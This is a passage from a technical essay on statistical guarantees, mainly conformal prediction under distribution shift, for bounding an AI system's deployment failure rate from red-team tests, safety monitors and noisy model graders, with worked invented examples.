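Under label shift, the weights depend on the label instead of the input. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift*, adapt weighted conformal prediction to this case. The label of a new case is unknown, so they try each possible label, give the new case that label's weight, and keep the label if its score meets the resulting threshold. Coverage is again at least 1 − α in finite samples if the weights are known, but if they are estimated, the guarantee holds only in the limit of large samples.

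The weights can be estimated without any target labels. Take the earlier monitor, which flags 90% of harmful transcripts and 5% of harmless ones. If it flags 6.7% of deployment transcripts, the harmful share q satisfies

0.9q + 0.05(1 − q) = 0.067,

so q is 2%. If half the test transcripts were harmful, each of those gets a weight of 0.02/0.5 = 0.04, and each harmless one gets 1.96. Yi, Tang and Wang (2025), in *Distribution-Free Prediction Sets for Regression under Target Shift*, extend the idea to numerical outcomes such as harmfulness grades. They look for weights on the outcomes that make the source inputs, once reweighted, match the target inputs.

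In a test on wine-quality data, Podkopaev and Ramdas found that estimated weights gave slightly lower coverage than true weights but much better coverage than no correction. However, each wine class made up at least 10% of each population. When harm is rare, the estimate of how common it is depends heavily on the monitor's false-alarm rate. If the monitor actually flags 6% of harmless transcripts rather than 5%, the same overall flag rate of 6.7% implies that only 0.8% of transcripts are harmful, and if it flags 6.7% of harmless transcripts, the estimate falls to zero.

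Even perfect weights restore only overall coverage, so the prediction sets can still miss every rare failure. Setting a separate threshold for each outcome avoids this without weights and is usually the better choice for a safety monitor.

### Prompts kept because an earlier model failed

Benchmark builders often test many candidate prompts on an existing model and keep those it fails. This makes the benchmark harder, but it also selects prompts partly by outcome, and reweighting by topic, language or length cannot correct for that.

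For example, suppose that on some topic an older model fails on 2% of deployment prompts. A new model fails on 30% of those prompts and on 0.5% of the rest, so its failure rate on the topic is 0.6% + 0.49%, or about 1.1%. On a benchmark made only of the older model's failures, its failure rate is 30%. If the same is true of every topic, reweighting the topics leaves the benchmark result at 30%. When the developer describes inputs only by topic, the new model's failure rate on inputs with the same description differs between the benchmark and deployment, which violates the covariate-shift assumption.

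This isn't label shift either. It would be if the builders had selected on the tested system's own outcomes, for instance by keeping all of its failed conversations and a random tenth of the others. Economists call this choice-based sampling, and weighting by outcome corrects for it. But the builders selected on the older model's failures, so the benchmark has no prompts on which only the new model fails. In the example, those prompts account for almost half of the new model's failures.

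The developer can fix this problem by treating the older model's result as part of the input. She runs the older model on a sample of deployment prompts and learns that it fails on 2% of them. Selection now depends only on something she has measured, but the benchmark contains no prompts that the older model passed, so it has no overlap with the other 98%. She can conclude only that the new model's failure rate is between 0.6% and 98.6%.

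The benchmark's builders could have prevented this by keeping a few of the prompts that the older model passed. From 100,candidate prompts drawn from deployment, they might keep all 2,000 that the older model failed and a random 1% of the 98,000 it passed, and give each of those 980 passed prompts a weight of 100. The new model would fail on about 600 of the 2,000 and about five of the 980. The weighted total is about 1,100 failures in 100,000, which recovers the true rate of 1.1%. The 2,980 prompts kept have an effective sample size of about 1,020.

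If nobody recorded how the selection worked, the developer can only assume how strong it was. Yang and colleagues sketch an analysis that expresses this assumption as a quantity γ. For a yes/no outcome, γ is the log-odds of failure in the source minus the log-odds of failure in the target for the same input. A γ of zero means covariate shift. In the example, the odds of failure are about 39 times as high in the benchmark as in deployment, so γ is about 3.7. The developer can't estimate γ from source outcomes and target inputs, so she would have to try a range of values and see how much the answer changes.

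## What can be guaranteed when the same inputs fail at a different rate?

Reweighting by input cannot correct for conditional shift, in which a given input has a different chance of failure in deployment than in the test. A developer who suspects such a shift can still get a guarantee if she assumes a limit on how far apart the two populations are. The guarantee depends heavily on how she measures that distance, especially when failures are rare.

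### Total variation distance

The total variation distance between two populations is the largest difference in any event's probability between them. If it is 0.03, no event is more than three percentage points more likely in the target than in the source. An outcome falling outside its prediction set is one such event, so sets that cover 95% of source cases cover at least 92% of target cases. The distance is measured over inputs and outcomes together, so the bound also holds under conditional shift.

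A system failure is also an event, and a difference of three percentage points matters much more here, because a failure rate of 0.1% in the source could be 3.1% in the target, or 31 times as high.

Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, prove a more general result for calibration cases that come from many different populations, such as logs collected while usage was changing. Let Z be the list of calibration cases followed by the new case, and let Zⁱ be the same list with case i and the new case swapped. The loss of coverage is then at most

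Σ w̃ᵢ d(Z, Zⁱ),

where d is the total variation distance and w̃ᵢ is the weight of case i, after scaling all weights (including a weight of 1 for the new case) so that they add up to 1. If the cases are independent and case i comes from a population at distance dᵢ from the new one, then d(Z, Zⁱ) is at most 2dᵢ − dᵢ². With every dᵢ equal to 0.03, the sum can reach 5.9 points, which is worse than the simple three-point argument. The theorem becomes useful when the distances vary, because the developer can give less weight to the cases she trusts least.

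These weights are easier to choose than importance weights because the developer fixes them in advance, without needing to know how the population has changed. Angelopoulos and colleagues suggest giving more weight to recent data. If each case counts 1% less than the one after it, and usage changed abruptly 300 cases ago, coverage falls by at most 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9 percentage points, however large the change was.

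Barber and colleagues tried such weights on 3,444 records of electricity transfers between two Australian states. Ordinary 90% intervals had 85.2% coverage, while weights that fell by 1% per step raised it to 89.0% and made the intervals about 7% wider. Weighting of this kind suits a population that drifts over time, but it helps less when all the calibration cases are red-team prompts and all the new ones come from users, because then there is no reason to give one calibration case more weight than another.

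The assumption of a small distance is also stronger than it may sound. Given equal numbers of inputs from two populations at distance d, the best possible classifier identifies an input's population correctly with probability (1 + d)/2. At a distance of 0.03, it is right only 51.5% of the time. A classifier could tell the two sets of prompts in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* apart almost perfectly, so their distance is close to 1 and the bound is useless.

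Barber and colleagues point out that their bound also holds with the distance between scores in place of the distance between full cases. The distance between scores can be far smaller, since two sets of prompts may differ in many ways that don't affect the scores. But this doesn't help to bound a failure rate. The score when measuring failures is whether the system failed, and the total variation distance between two yes/no outcomes is the difference between the two failure rates, which is what the developer was trying to find out.

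### Limits that suit rare failures

A cap on a ratio works better for rare failures than a cap on a difference. Suppose no combination of input and outcome is more than twice as common in the target as in the source. Failures are at most twice as common in the target, so a rate of 0.1% can rise only to 0.2%. Misses also at most double, so 95% coverage can fall as low as 90%.

Barber and colleagues derive a bound of this kind by treating the source as a contaminated version of the target. If a share 1 − ε of source cases come from the target population and the rest come from anywhere, the miss rate in the target is at most α/(1 − ε). When ε is one half, the bound is 2α, which is the same factor of two. They recommend the multiplicative bound when the tolerated error rate α is very small, because the increase it allows is proportional to α.

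Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Validation*, use a family of distances called f-divergences, which average some function of the density ratio. One example lies between the two limits above. Let w be the ratio of target density to source density for a case, and let

ρ = ½ × (source average of (w − 1)²).

This allows a few cases to become much more common, as long as most do not. To see what it implies for a failure rate, let F be 1 if the system fails and 0 otherwise, and let p and q be the failure rates in the source and the target. Then q is the source average of wF, and since w averages to 1,

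q − p = source average of (w − 1)(F − p).

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this average is at most the square root of 2ρ times the standard deviation of F, so

q ≤ p + √(2ρp(1 − p)).

Similarly, source coverage of c can fall to c − √(2ρc(1 − c)) but no lower. The table compares the three limits.

| Assumed limit on the shift | 95% coverage could fall to | A 0.1% failure rate could rise to |
|---|---|---|
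| Total variation distance of 0.03 | 92% | 3.1% |
| ρ of 0.01 | 91.9% | 0.55% |
| Density ratio of 2 | 90% | 0.2% |

The three limits are similar for 95% coverage but differ by a factor of 15 for rare failures.

A developer can also start from the coverage she wants and build sets that keep it for every target within the limit. Cauchois and colleagues show that she only needs to run the ordinary method at a higher coverage level, which depends on ρ and the desired coverage but not on the data. For 95% coverage at every target with ρ up to 0.01, she would calibrate at about 97.3% on the source.

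The ratio cap cannot hold if deployment includes any new kind of input. If one deployment conversation in 1,000 is of a kind the testers never tried, the density ratio for those conversations is infinite, although the total variation distance might be only 0.001. The developer can combine the two limits by allowing a share η of deployment to be anything and capping the ratio at c for the rest. The failure rate in deployment is then at most η + cp, where p is the source failure rate. With η at 0.1%, c at 2 and p at 0.1%, the bound is 0.3%, a third of which comes from inputs the developer knows nothing about.

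All of these figures are for a known source rate p. If she has only an upper confidence bound on p, she can use that bound instead, and the results hold with the same confidence because each formula increases with p over the range that matters here.

### How large a shift to allow for

The calculations above are easy once someone has chosen the limit, but choosing it is difficult. Cauchois and colleagues propose estimating it from variation within the source data. Their procedure picks a random direction in the space of inputs, orders the calibration cases along it, and finds the stretch with the worst coverage among those that contain at least a set share of the cases, such as a third. It repeats this for many directions and raises the threshold until coverage in the worst stretch is adequate for nearly all directions. That threshold corresponds to some value of ρ, which then serves as the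 limit for shifts of every kind.

They call the procedure heuristic, and its results are encouraging. Other researchers had built new test sets for the standard image datasets CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, following the original instructions as closely as they could. Ordinary conformal sets with nominal coverage of 95% and 90% covered only 88% and 80% of the new images. The robust sets consistently had higher coverage and were not much larger. In a separate test, which applied artificial shifts to nine regression datasets, a fixed ρ of 0.01 raised average coverage above the nominal level on five where the ordinary method had fallen short. The actual shift was larger than 0.01 on all five, but it was evidently not the most harmful shift of its size.

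This way of choosing ρ works only if the system makes some errors on the test prompts. If it passes every prompt, its observed failure rate is zero in every stretch of inputs, so the data give no reason to allow for any shift. The estimate is therefore least informative for the systems that a developer is most likely to release.

The developer can measure how much the inputs have shifted in deployment, and it would help a great deal if the size of that shift predicted the size of the conditional shift, which she can't observe. Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler (2024), in *Beyond Reweighting*, looked for such a relationship in two large projects that repeated social-science experiments at many sites. The data cover 680 studies at 65 sites, testing 25 hypotheses. For each hypothesis, they took every pair of sites, treated one as the source and the other as the target, and hid the target's outcomes.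 They then tried to predict the effect found at the target site, using participants' characteristics such as age, gender, education and political ideology.

After reweighting on these characteristics, nominal 95% intervals had less than 95% coverage and sometimes did worse than intervals that ignored the shift, because they left out much of the remaining uncertainty. Jin et al. also cite earlier work on welfare-to-work experiments, in which differences in participants' characteristics explained less than 10% of the differences between sites.

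The size of the covariate shift was more informative. Jin and colleagues measured it by dividing the difference between the two sites' means on each characteristic by the source's standard deviation, then taking the root mean square across characteristics. For conditional shift, they took the average error in the target of predictions based on the source, and divided it by the standard deviation of those errors in the source. On these scales, conditional shift was smaller than covariate shift for most pairs of sites. Intervals that assumed it was smaller reached 95% coverage for most hypotheses and were much narrower than worst-case intervals. For a chosen confidence level, Jin and colleagues suggest treating the ratio of conditional to covariate shift as roughly normal, with a standard deviation of about 0.75, which would put the 95% limit on conditional shift at about 1.5 times the covariate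 shift. With other measures, the pattern disappeared or the intervals became much wider.

Their explanation is that sites differ in many small, random ways. If the share of each small group of people varies randomly and independently, then observed and unobserved characteristics shift by similar amounts relative to their natural spread. Some of the variation in outcomes comes from things that don't shift, such as the random assignment of treatments, so the standardised conditional shift tends to be smaller than the standardised shift in observed characteristics.

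I would not expect this to carry over from red-team prompts to deployment.

Jin and colleagues limit their conclusions to studies whose organisers tried to keep conditions the same, and say the pattern may fail when the recruitment strategy changes. Red-teamers deliberately choose their prompts differently from ordinary users. The pattern is more plausible between two months of logs from the same product, or between its users in two similar countries.

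Even there, the bound on rare failures would be loose. Suppose the input features differ by 0.2 standard deviations on average, and the source failure rate is 0.1%. The standard deviation of a yes/no outcome this rare is about 3.2 percentage points. If the inputs predict failures poorly, a conditional shift of up to 0.2 standard deviations could add up to 0.63 points, raising the failure rate to about 0.7%.

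### What ungraded deployment inputs can add

A developer can see from deployment logs how the inputs have changed, but not which inputs led to failures. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (Han, Qu and colleagues, 2026) proves how this limits a developer who wants coverage for each outcome separately, as she should when failures are rare.

An invented example shows how the proof works. Suppose 20% of deployment inputs are long agent sessions and the rest are short chats. In one possible world, 1% of chats fail and no sessions do. In another, 1% of chats and 4% of sessions fail, and the failing sessions are scattered at random. The source data and the deployment inputs are identical in both worlds, so any method that uses only these must produce the same sets in both. In the second world, half of all failures occur in sessions. To include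 "failure" in the sets of at least 90% of failing cases, a method must include it for at least 80% of sessions, even if it catches every failing chat. In the first world, where no sessions fail, all of those warnings are false, and they affect at least 16% of all inputs.

Coverage without labels is therefore possible, since a set that contains every outcome always contains the true one. But a method that guarantees coverage in both worlds must give needlessly large sets in at least one of them. Randomising the sets doesn't help. Nor do more logs, because even if the developer knew the source population and the deployment inputs perfectly, she still couldn't tell which world she was in. Under covariate shift, she could approach the right answer as her data grew, despite the impossibility result of Yang and colleagues. Han and colleagues note that assumptions such as covariate shift, label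 shift or a cap on the density ratio avoid the problem by ruling out some of the possible worlds in advance.

One popular way to manage without graded cases is to let a classifier grade them. The developer runs her classifier on deployment inputs, treats its predictions as the true outcomes (pseudo-labels), and calibrates on those. Siahkali, Verma and Gupta (2026), in *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift*, prove that coverage is then at least

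1 − α − (source loss) − (shift term).

The source loss counts 1 for each case the classifier gets wrong in the source and a fraction for each case it gets right by a narrow margin. The shift term is the average distance inputs move within each class, times the most that a unit of movement can change the classifier's margin. If nominal coverage is 80%, the source loss is 10% and the shift term is 15%, coverage is at least 55%. The proof assumes that every class is equally common in both populations and that inputs within a class move only a limited distance. The developer can't check either assumption from ungraded inputs alone.

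Pseudo-labels make the classifier look better than it is, because the label it predicts always has the lowest score, and the resulting thresholds are too strict. Siahkali and colleagues reduce the problem by replacing the pseudo-label with a random label when the classifier's uncertainty exceeds a cutoff, which they set using labelled source data. They tested both versions on images with added noise. The table gives their results at the strongest noise level, with a nominal coverage of 80%. Sizes are the average number of labels per set.

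| Images | Source thresholds | Pseudo-labels | With random labels | Size with random labels | Size with true target labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits (MNIST) | 24% | 33% | 53% | 2.3 | 5.5 |
| Photos, 10 classes (CIFAR-10) | 30% | 29% | 78% | 4.8 | 5.1 |
| Photos, 100 classes (CIFAR-100) | 56% | 26% | 86% | 24.6 | 17.1 |

The random labels clearly help, but coverage is still too low for digits and too high for the 100-class photos. Without true labels, a user couldn't tell which had happened. For the 100-class photos, plain pseudo-labels were much worse than keeping the source thresholds. A safety team that lets an automated monitor grade deployment conversations faces the same risk, because if the monitor misses a new kind of failure, the pseudo-labels will omit it too.

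### What graded deployment cases can add

A few graded cases are more useful if part of the source model still holds in the target. Wang and Qiao (2025), in *Conformal Prediction Under Generalized Covariate Shift with Posterior Drift*, assume that an input more likely to fail than another in the source is also more likely to fail in the target, although both probabilities may have changed. A product change that multiplies every conversation's odds of failure by ten satisfies this assumption. Giving the system a code-execution tool might violate it by making coding requests riskier than medical questions when they were previously safer.

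When the ranking stays the same, the developer can keep the source model's scores and only has to move the threshold. Wang and Qiao set a threshold for each outcome using source and target cases together, with weights for how much more common each input is in the target than in the source among cases with that outcome. Their coverage proof requires these weights to be known exactly. Coverage would hold without the ranking assumption, which keeps the sets reasonably small. In practice, the developer would have to estimate the weights for failures from those seen in deployment, which is hard when failures are rare.

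She can avoid such assumptions by calibrating on graded target cases alone. Han and colleagues

 calculate how many she needs for a guarantee that holds for every outcome at once, with confidence 1 − δ. With K possible outcomes, the smallest usable number m of graded cases per outcome is the first for which

(1 − α)ᵐ ≤ δ/(2K).

For 60 classes, 90% coverage and 95% confidence, m is 74 graded cases per class. For a yes/no outcome at 95% coverage and the same confidence, it is 86. If 1% of deployment conversations fail, finding 86 failures takes about 8,600 graded conversations, which is enough to estimate the failure rate quite accurately by counting. The sets are also large when the number of graded cases is close to m. In a test on recognising 60 human actions from video, sets built from 79 graded cases per class were 4.4 times as large as those from ordinary target calibration, which has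 no such confidence guarantee. With 149 cases per class, they were 2.25 times as large.

The same study shows why high overall coverage doesn't justify skipping this work. At a nominal 90%, thresholds calibrated on clip art covered 98.1% of real photographs, but only 19.2% of those in the worst of 65 classes. Using a separate source threshold for each class raised coverage in the worst class to 86.4%. On a shift from sketches to photographs, separate thresholds raised coverage in the worst class from 45.6% to 61.7%, but lowered average coverage in the weakest tenth of classes from 86.9% to 78.0% and nearly tripled the size of the sets. When the camera system and dataset changed for the action videos, separate thresholds made almost no difference, and coverage in the worst class stayed near zero. Han and colleagues found nothing in the source thresholds that could have been used to predict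 which of these results would occur.

### Populations as draws from a wider collection

A developer with graded data from several earlier populations can observe how much they differ, instead of assuming a limit on the difference. The populations might be earlier releases, or different customers of the same release. Dunn, Wasserman and Ramdas (2018), in *Distribution-Free Prediction Sets for Two-Layer Hierarchical Models*, treat each population as a random draw from a wider collection, and each case as a random draw from its population. They aim to predict a case from a new population, such as a measurement from a new patient in a study that measures each patient several times.

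Pooling all the earlier cases and running ordinary conformal prediction isn't valid here, because cases from the same population tend to resemble one another, so a case from a new population is not exchangeable with them. Dunn and colleagues' simplest valid method is to pick one case at random from each earlier population and calibrate on those. This ignores most of the data, so they also combine the results of many such picks. At a nominal level of 95%, they can prove only 90% coverage for the combined version, although its coverage in practice is close to 95%.

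*Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data* (Lee, Barber and Willett, 2023) gives a method that uses every case and keeps the full guarantee. With K calibration populations, each population gets a weight of 1/(K + 1), split equally among its cases. The remaining 1/(K + 1) goes to a score of infinity, which stands for the new population. The threshold is the weighted quantile of all these scores. Coverage is at least 1 − α, and if no scores are tied, it exceeds 1 − α by at most 2/(K + 1).

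The 95% threshold is infinite whenever the imaginary score has more than 5% of the weight, which happens if the number of populations, K, is below 19, regardless of the number of cases. A million graded conversations from ten populations still give an infinite threshold, because they contain only ten examples of how one population differs from another.

This guarantee holds on average over populations as well as cases. Coverage of 95% could mean 100% in 19 populations out of 20 and 0% in the other. Lee and colleagues offer a stronger guarantee for repeated measurements of the same input, such as several responses to one prompt. It limits the average squared miss rate across inputs, which penalises misses concentrated on a few inputs. A method that misses 5% of the time on every prompt has an average squared miss rate of 0.25%, while one that always misses on 5% of prompts and never on the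 others has 5%.

For a release decision, the developer would rather bound the next population's overall failure rate, which she can do by treating each population's rate as a single score. Suppose she knows the rates in 19 earlier populations, and the next one is exchangeable with them. Each of the 20 is equally likely to have the highest rate, so the next one has the highest with probability 1/20, and the highest earlier rate is a 95% upper bound. With 18 earlier populations the probability is 1/19, or 5.3%, which is slightly above the 5% allowed, and with five it is 1/6. A 95% interval with both a lower and an upper limit requires 39 earlier populations.

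In practice she has only estimates of the earlier rates. She could compute a 99% upper confidence bound for each and take the highest. The next population's rate can exceed this only if it is the highest of the 20, or if the bound was too low for the earlier population with the highest true rate. The first has probability 5% and the second at most 1%, so the next population's rate is within the highest bound with probability at least 94%. If she tested 520 independent prompts from each of the 19 populations and saw no failures, the highest bound would be 0.88%. If all 9,880 failure-free prompts had instead come from the population of interest, the 95% bound would be 0.03%. Much of the difference arises because the first bound is for a population she has not tested.

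The assumption that populations are exchangeable is hard to defend for successive releases, since newer models are more capable and people use them for different things. The developer could give older releases less weight, as Barber and colleagues do with older cases, but then no number of past releases may be enough. If the new release has weight 1, a finite bound at the 95% level requires the earlier releases to have a total weight of at least 19. If each release counts 10% less than the one after it, that total can never reach 9. Even with equal weights, the developer would need 19 past releases, which would take a company that releases a model every two months more than three years of graded deployments.

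Customers of a single release are more numerous and probably more alike. A developer who has graded conversations from 19 randomly chosen customers could make a 95% claim about a twentieth customer. That claim would not extend to the next model, or to new kinds of customers who signed up after she drew the sample.

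## How would a red-team result be turned into a deployment bound?

Suppose a developer has tested a system on 2,000 prompts of three kinds, and human reviewers have graded every answer. The developer also knows from beta-test logs how common each kind is in users' conversations. All the figures are invented.

| Group | Prompts | Failures | Failure rate | Share of deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
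| Attacks | 1,000 | 80 | 8% | 0.5% |
| Sensitive requests | 800 | 8 | 1% | 9.5% |
| Ordinary requests | 200 | 0 | 0% | 90% |

The raw failure rate is 88 in 2,000, or 4.4%. But half of the test prompts are attacks, compared with one deployment conversation in 200. Weighting each group's failure rate by its share of deployment gives

0.005 × 8% + 0.095 × 1% + 0.9 × 0% = 0.135%.

At a million conversations a day, that is 1,350 failures, 400 of them in attacks. The estimate assumes each group fails at the same rate in deployment as in the test.

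### The ordinary prompts dominate the bound

An ordinary prompt has an importance weight of 0.9/0.1 = 9, a sensitive one 0.24 and an attack 0.01. The 2,000 prompts have an effective sample size of about 246, not much more than the number of ordinary prompts.

The usual standard error for a weighted average is misleading here because it treats the observed failure rate of zero in the ordinary group as exact. It comes to 0.034 percentage points, which gives a 95% upper bound of 0.19%. But a system that fails on 1% of ordinary prompts has a 13% chance of passing all 200, and its failure rate in deployment would be about 1.04%.

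For a valid overall bound, the developer needs an exact binomial upper bound for each of the three groups. If she sets each at 98.33% confidence, which splits the 5% error equally, the chance that any of them is too low is at most 5%. She then weights each bound by its group's share of deployment and adds them up.

| Group | Upper bound on failure rate | Contribution to the total |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 10.0% | 0.050 points |
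| Sensitive requests | 2.05% | 0.195 points |
| Ordinary requests | 2.03% | 1.824 points |
| All deployment | | 2.07% |

The bound is about 15 times the reweighted estimate, and 88% of it comes from the group with no failures. If she ran another 9,000 attack prompts and 8% of them failed too, the bound would fall only from 2.069% to 2.062%. Another 1,000 ordinary prompts without a failure would reduce it to 0.55%.

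She could also divide the 5% error unequally, provided she chooses the split before seeing the results. With 4% for the ordinary group and 0.5% for each of the others, the bound is 1.71%. Even if she knew the failure rates for attacks and sensitive requests exactly, the bound would still be 1.47% because there are only 200 ordinary prompts.

The deployment shares affect the estimate more than the bound. If attacks rose from 0.5% to 2% of conversations and ordinary requests fell by the same amount, the estimate would nearly double to 0.255%, while the bound would rise only to 2.19%.

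### Three hundred deployment conversations

Now suppose the developer draws 300 conversations at random from the beta test, and reviewers find no failures. The exact binomial bound is 0.99%, less than half the bound from the 2,000 red-team prompts. This bound assumes that the sample is random and that later use resembles the beta test, but it requires no assumption about how red-team testing relates to deployment. Qiu and colleagues likewise use the average over the target sample when no condition links the two populations.

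If the true failure rate is 0.135%, her sample of 300 conversations had about a two-thirds chance of containing no failures. A single failure would have raised the bound to 1.57%. The sample also provides almost no evidence about attacks, since it probably contains only one or two. If the harm that worries her comes mainly from attackers, the red-team rate of 8% is more informative than any average over deployment.

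If she assumes that group rates carry over, she can pool the two datasets. About 270 of the 300 conversations will be ordinary, which gives her 470 ordinary cases without a failure. With the unequal split of the error, the pooled bound is 0.88%. Adding the 2,000 red-team prompts therefore lowers the bound she already had from the 300 conversations by about a tenth.

### What RECaST would add

RECaST could use the same 300 conversations to recalibrate a classifier fitted to the red-team results. If the classifier uses only the group as input, it needs a finite log-odds of failure for ordinary requests, but zero failures in 200 would give minus infinity. A common fix is to add half a failure and half a success, which makes the rate 0.25% and the log-odds about −6.

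If the random multiplier β is always 1 (δ = 1 and γ = 0), the predicted failure rate in deployment is 0.36%. This is higher than the reweighted estimate only because of the added half-failure. If γ is 0.01, the prediction doubles to 0.72%, because β is then occasionally negative and even the safest conversations get a higher predicted risk.

The 300 clean conversations are only about three times as likely under γ = 0 as under the larger γ, so the predicted rate depends heavily on the prior. Suppose she considers just these two values. If she initially thinks them equally likely, the predicted rate is 0.45%. It is 0.37% if she starts with odds of ten to one in favour of γ = 0, and 0.64% if she starts with odds of ten to one against it.

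All three predictions are below 0.99%, but none of them is an upper confidence bound. They depend on a model and a prior, and if either is wrong, they can be too low much more than 5% of the time. The 95th percentile of the posterior distribution has the same problem, because it depends on the same model and prior. The coverage theorem of Hickey and colleagues doesn't solve this, because it applies only to numerical outcomes.

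Unlike the binomial bound, RECaST gives a separate prediction for each conversation. With a more detailed classifier, these predictions could help the developer decide which conversations to review. If some of the 300 had failed, the fit would also have shown whether the failures occurred where the classifier predicted them.

### If failure rates within groups change

Real attackers may be more skilled than the red team, or the deployed system may have tools that the tested one lacked. To allow for this, suppose that each group's failure rate in deployment is at most Γ times its rate in the test. Both the estimate and the bound from red-team data then grow in proportion to Γ, until some group's rate reaches 100%. The bound from deployment conversations stays the same because it does not use the test results.

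| Γ | Reweighted estimate | Bound from 2,000 test prompts | Bound with 1,000 more ordinary prompts, none failed | Bound from 300 deployment conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.135% | 2.07% | 0.55% | 0.99% |
| 2 | 0.27% | 4.1% | 1.1% | 0.99% |
| 5 | 0.68% | 10.3% | 2.8% | 0.99% |
| 10 | 1.35% | 20.7% | 5.5% | 0.99% |

With the extra 1,000 ordinary prompts, the red-team bound is better than the deployment bound only if Γ is below 1.8. The original bound is much more sensitive to changes in ordinary requests than to changes in attacks. It rises from 2.07% to 2.52% if only attacks become ten times as successful, but to about 18.5% if only ordinary requests fail ten times as often.

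The 300 deployment conversations provide a weak check on Γ. If the true test rate, weighted by deployment shares, were exactly 0.135%, finding no failures in the 300 conversations would rule out a Γ above about 7 with 95% confidence, but a threefold increase could easily go unnoticed.

### Errors in grading

So far, the reviewers have made no mistakes. Many evaluations use a language model as the grader instead, because human grading is slow and expensive, and for rare failures even a small error rate can produce most of the reported failures. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, use the relation

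flagged rate = FPR + (TPR − FPR) × true failure rate,

where TPR, the true positive rate, is the share of failures that the grader flags, and FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of harmless answers that it flags. If the grader catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers, a true rate of 0.1% produces a flagged rate of 1.09%. More than nine in ten flags are false.

Reweighting can amplify these errors. Each of the 200 ordinary prompts in the red-team set represents 0.45% of deployment, so one false flag among them would add 0.45 percentage points to an estimate of 0.135%. Human reviewers should check every flag in a group with such large weights.

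The developer can solve this equation for the true failure rate, just as she could estimate the share of harmful transcripts from a monitor's flags. Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978, and Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) apply it to model graders in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. They estimate the two error rates from a small human-graded sample and include the uncertainty of those estimates in a confidence interval. In simulations with 200 human-graded cases, their 95% intervals contained the true rate close to 95% of the time at all 21 rates tested, from 0% to 100% in steps of five points. Intervals that ignored grading error almost never contained the true rate at most of those settings.

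The red-team set can serve as the human-graded sample. Suppose the grader flags 79 of the set's 88 failures and 19 of its 1,912 harmless answers, and then flags 1,090 of 100,000 deployment conversations. Corrected for the grader's errors, the deployment failure rate is 0.11%.

Feng and colleagues use such data to test whether the failure rate is below a chosen tolerance. They convert the tolerance into a flagged rate with the equation above, then subtract a margin for the uncertainty in the flagged rate and in both error rates. With a 5% risk of wrongly certifying the system, the lowest tolerance at which it would pass here is about 0.53%. Nearly all of the margin comes from uncertainty in the false positive rate, which the developer estimated from only those 19 mistakes. The method uses normal approximations, which Feng and colleagues warn may lose precision when failures are rare.

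A bound of 0.53% is much lower than the 0.99% from 300 conversations, but it holds only if the grader makes errors at the same rates in deployment as on red-team prompts. If the grader wrongly flagged 0.5% of harmless deployment answers instead of 1%, the same 1,090 flags would imply a true rate of 0.66%, which is above the bound.

Graders' error rates vary. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) examined answers from four open-weight models under five kinds of attack. People labelled 6,642 answers that one automated grader had flagged as harmful, and agreed with it on only 22% of them. The study also tested four other graders on a subset balanced between harmful and harmless answers. On direct requests without an attack, one of these graders correctly judged 45% of answers from Llama-3.1-8B and 58% of those from a larger Gemma model. These were hard cases, because the selection excluded every refusal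 that the original grader had recognised. Accuracy should be higher on ordinary conversations, but the variation is a good reason not to use error rates measured on a different model or attack.

### Sampling the human grades from deployment

The developer doesn't need error rates measured elsewhere if the human-graded sample comes from deployment. She can then use prediction-powered inference, which works whatever the model grader's error rates are. Here, that means taking the human grade minus the model grade (each 1 for a failure, 0 otherwise), averaging it over the sample, and adding the result to the flagged share of all conversations. Suppose reviewers grade 1,000 random deployment conversations and find one failure, while the model flags 11. The correction is −10/1,000, or −1 percentage point, so the flagged share of 1.09% becomes an estimated failure rate of 0.09%.

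This method does not work if the human grades come from the red-team set. In that set, the true failure rate is 4.4% and the grader flags 4.9%, so the correction subtracts only 0.5 points and the estimate for deployment is 0.59%, nearly six times the true rate of 0.1%. For this reason, Lee and colleagues prefer the Rogan–Gladen correction, which allows the failure rate to change as long as the grader's two error rates do not. A random deployment sample is safer still, because it does not require the failure rate or the error rates to stay the same.

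When failures are rare, however, a model grader may save very little human work. With 1,000 human grades, the prediction-powered estimate in this example has a standard error of about 0.32 percentage points, compared with 0.10 points for the human grades alone. A refinement called PPI++ multiplies the model's grades by a weight between 0 and 1. According to *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), it does at least as well as human grades alone in large samples. The best weight here is about 0.08, and with it 1,000 human grades are only as precise as about 1,080 would be without the grader.

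The Rogan–Gladen correction has the same weakness. Lee and colleagues derive a condition under which it is more precise than using the same number of human grades to estimate the failure rate directly. At a true rate of 0.1%, a grader that catches 90% of failures meets this condition only if it wrongly flags fewer than about seven harmless answers in 10,000. None of the seven graders they tested met the condition on human preferences between chatbot answers, although one did on an easier benchmark. Human grading is also imperfect at this scale. *A Coin Flip for Safety* reports that its researchers checked 90 of the hired labellers' decisions and agreed with 95% of them. That is reassuring for that study, but too low to measure a rate of 0.1%.

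If the human-graded sample contains no failures, PPI++ gives the automated grader a weight of zero and reports a failure rate of zero with a standard error of zero. The developer must then use the exact bound for a sample with no failures. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* sets a minimum of 15 human grades, but at a failure rate of 0.1%, a sample of 15 conversations has a 98.5% chance of containing no failures.

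*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) compares both kinds of correction and leaves open what to do when a grader's error rates depend on the input.

The real-data tests in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* include win rates of 45% and 52%, so the paper offers little guidance on rare failures. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) is more cautious and restricts the error rates to a plausible range. If the developer is sure only that her grader catches at least 80% of failures and wrongly flags between 0.5% and 1.5% of harmless answers, a flagged rate of 1.09% means the true failure rate could be anywhere from zero to 0.74%.

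### Failures that the grader misses

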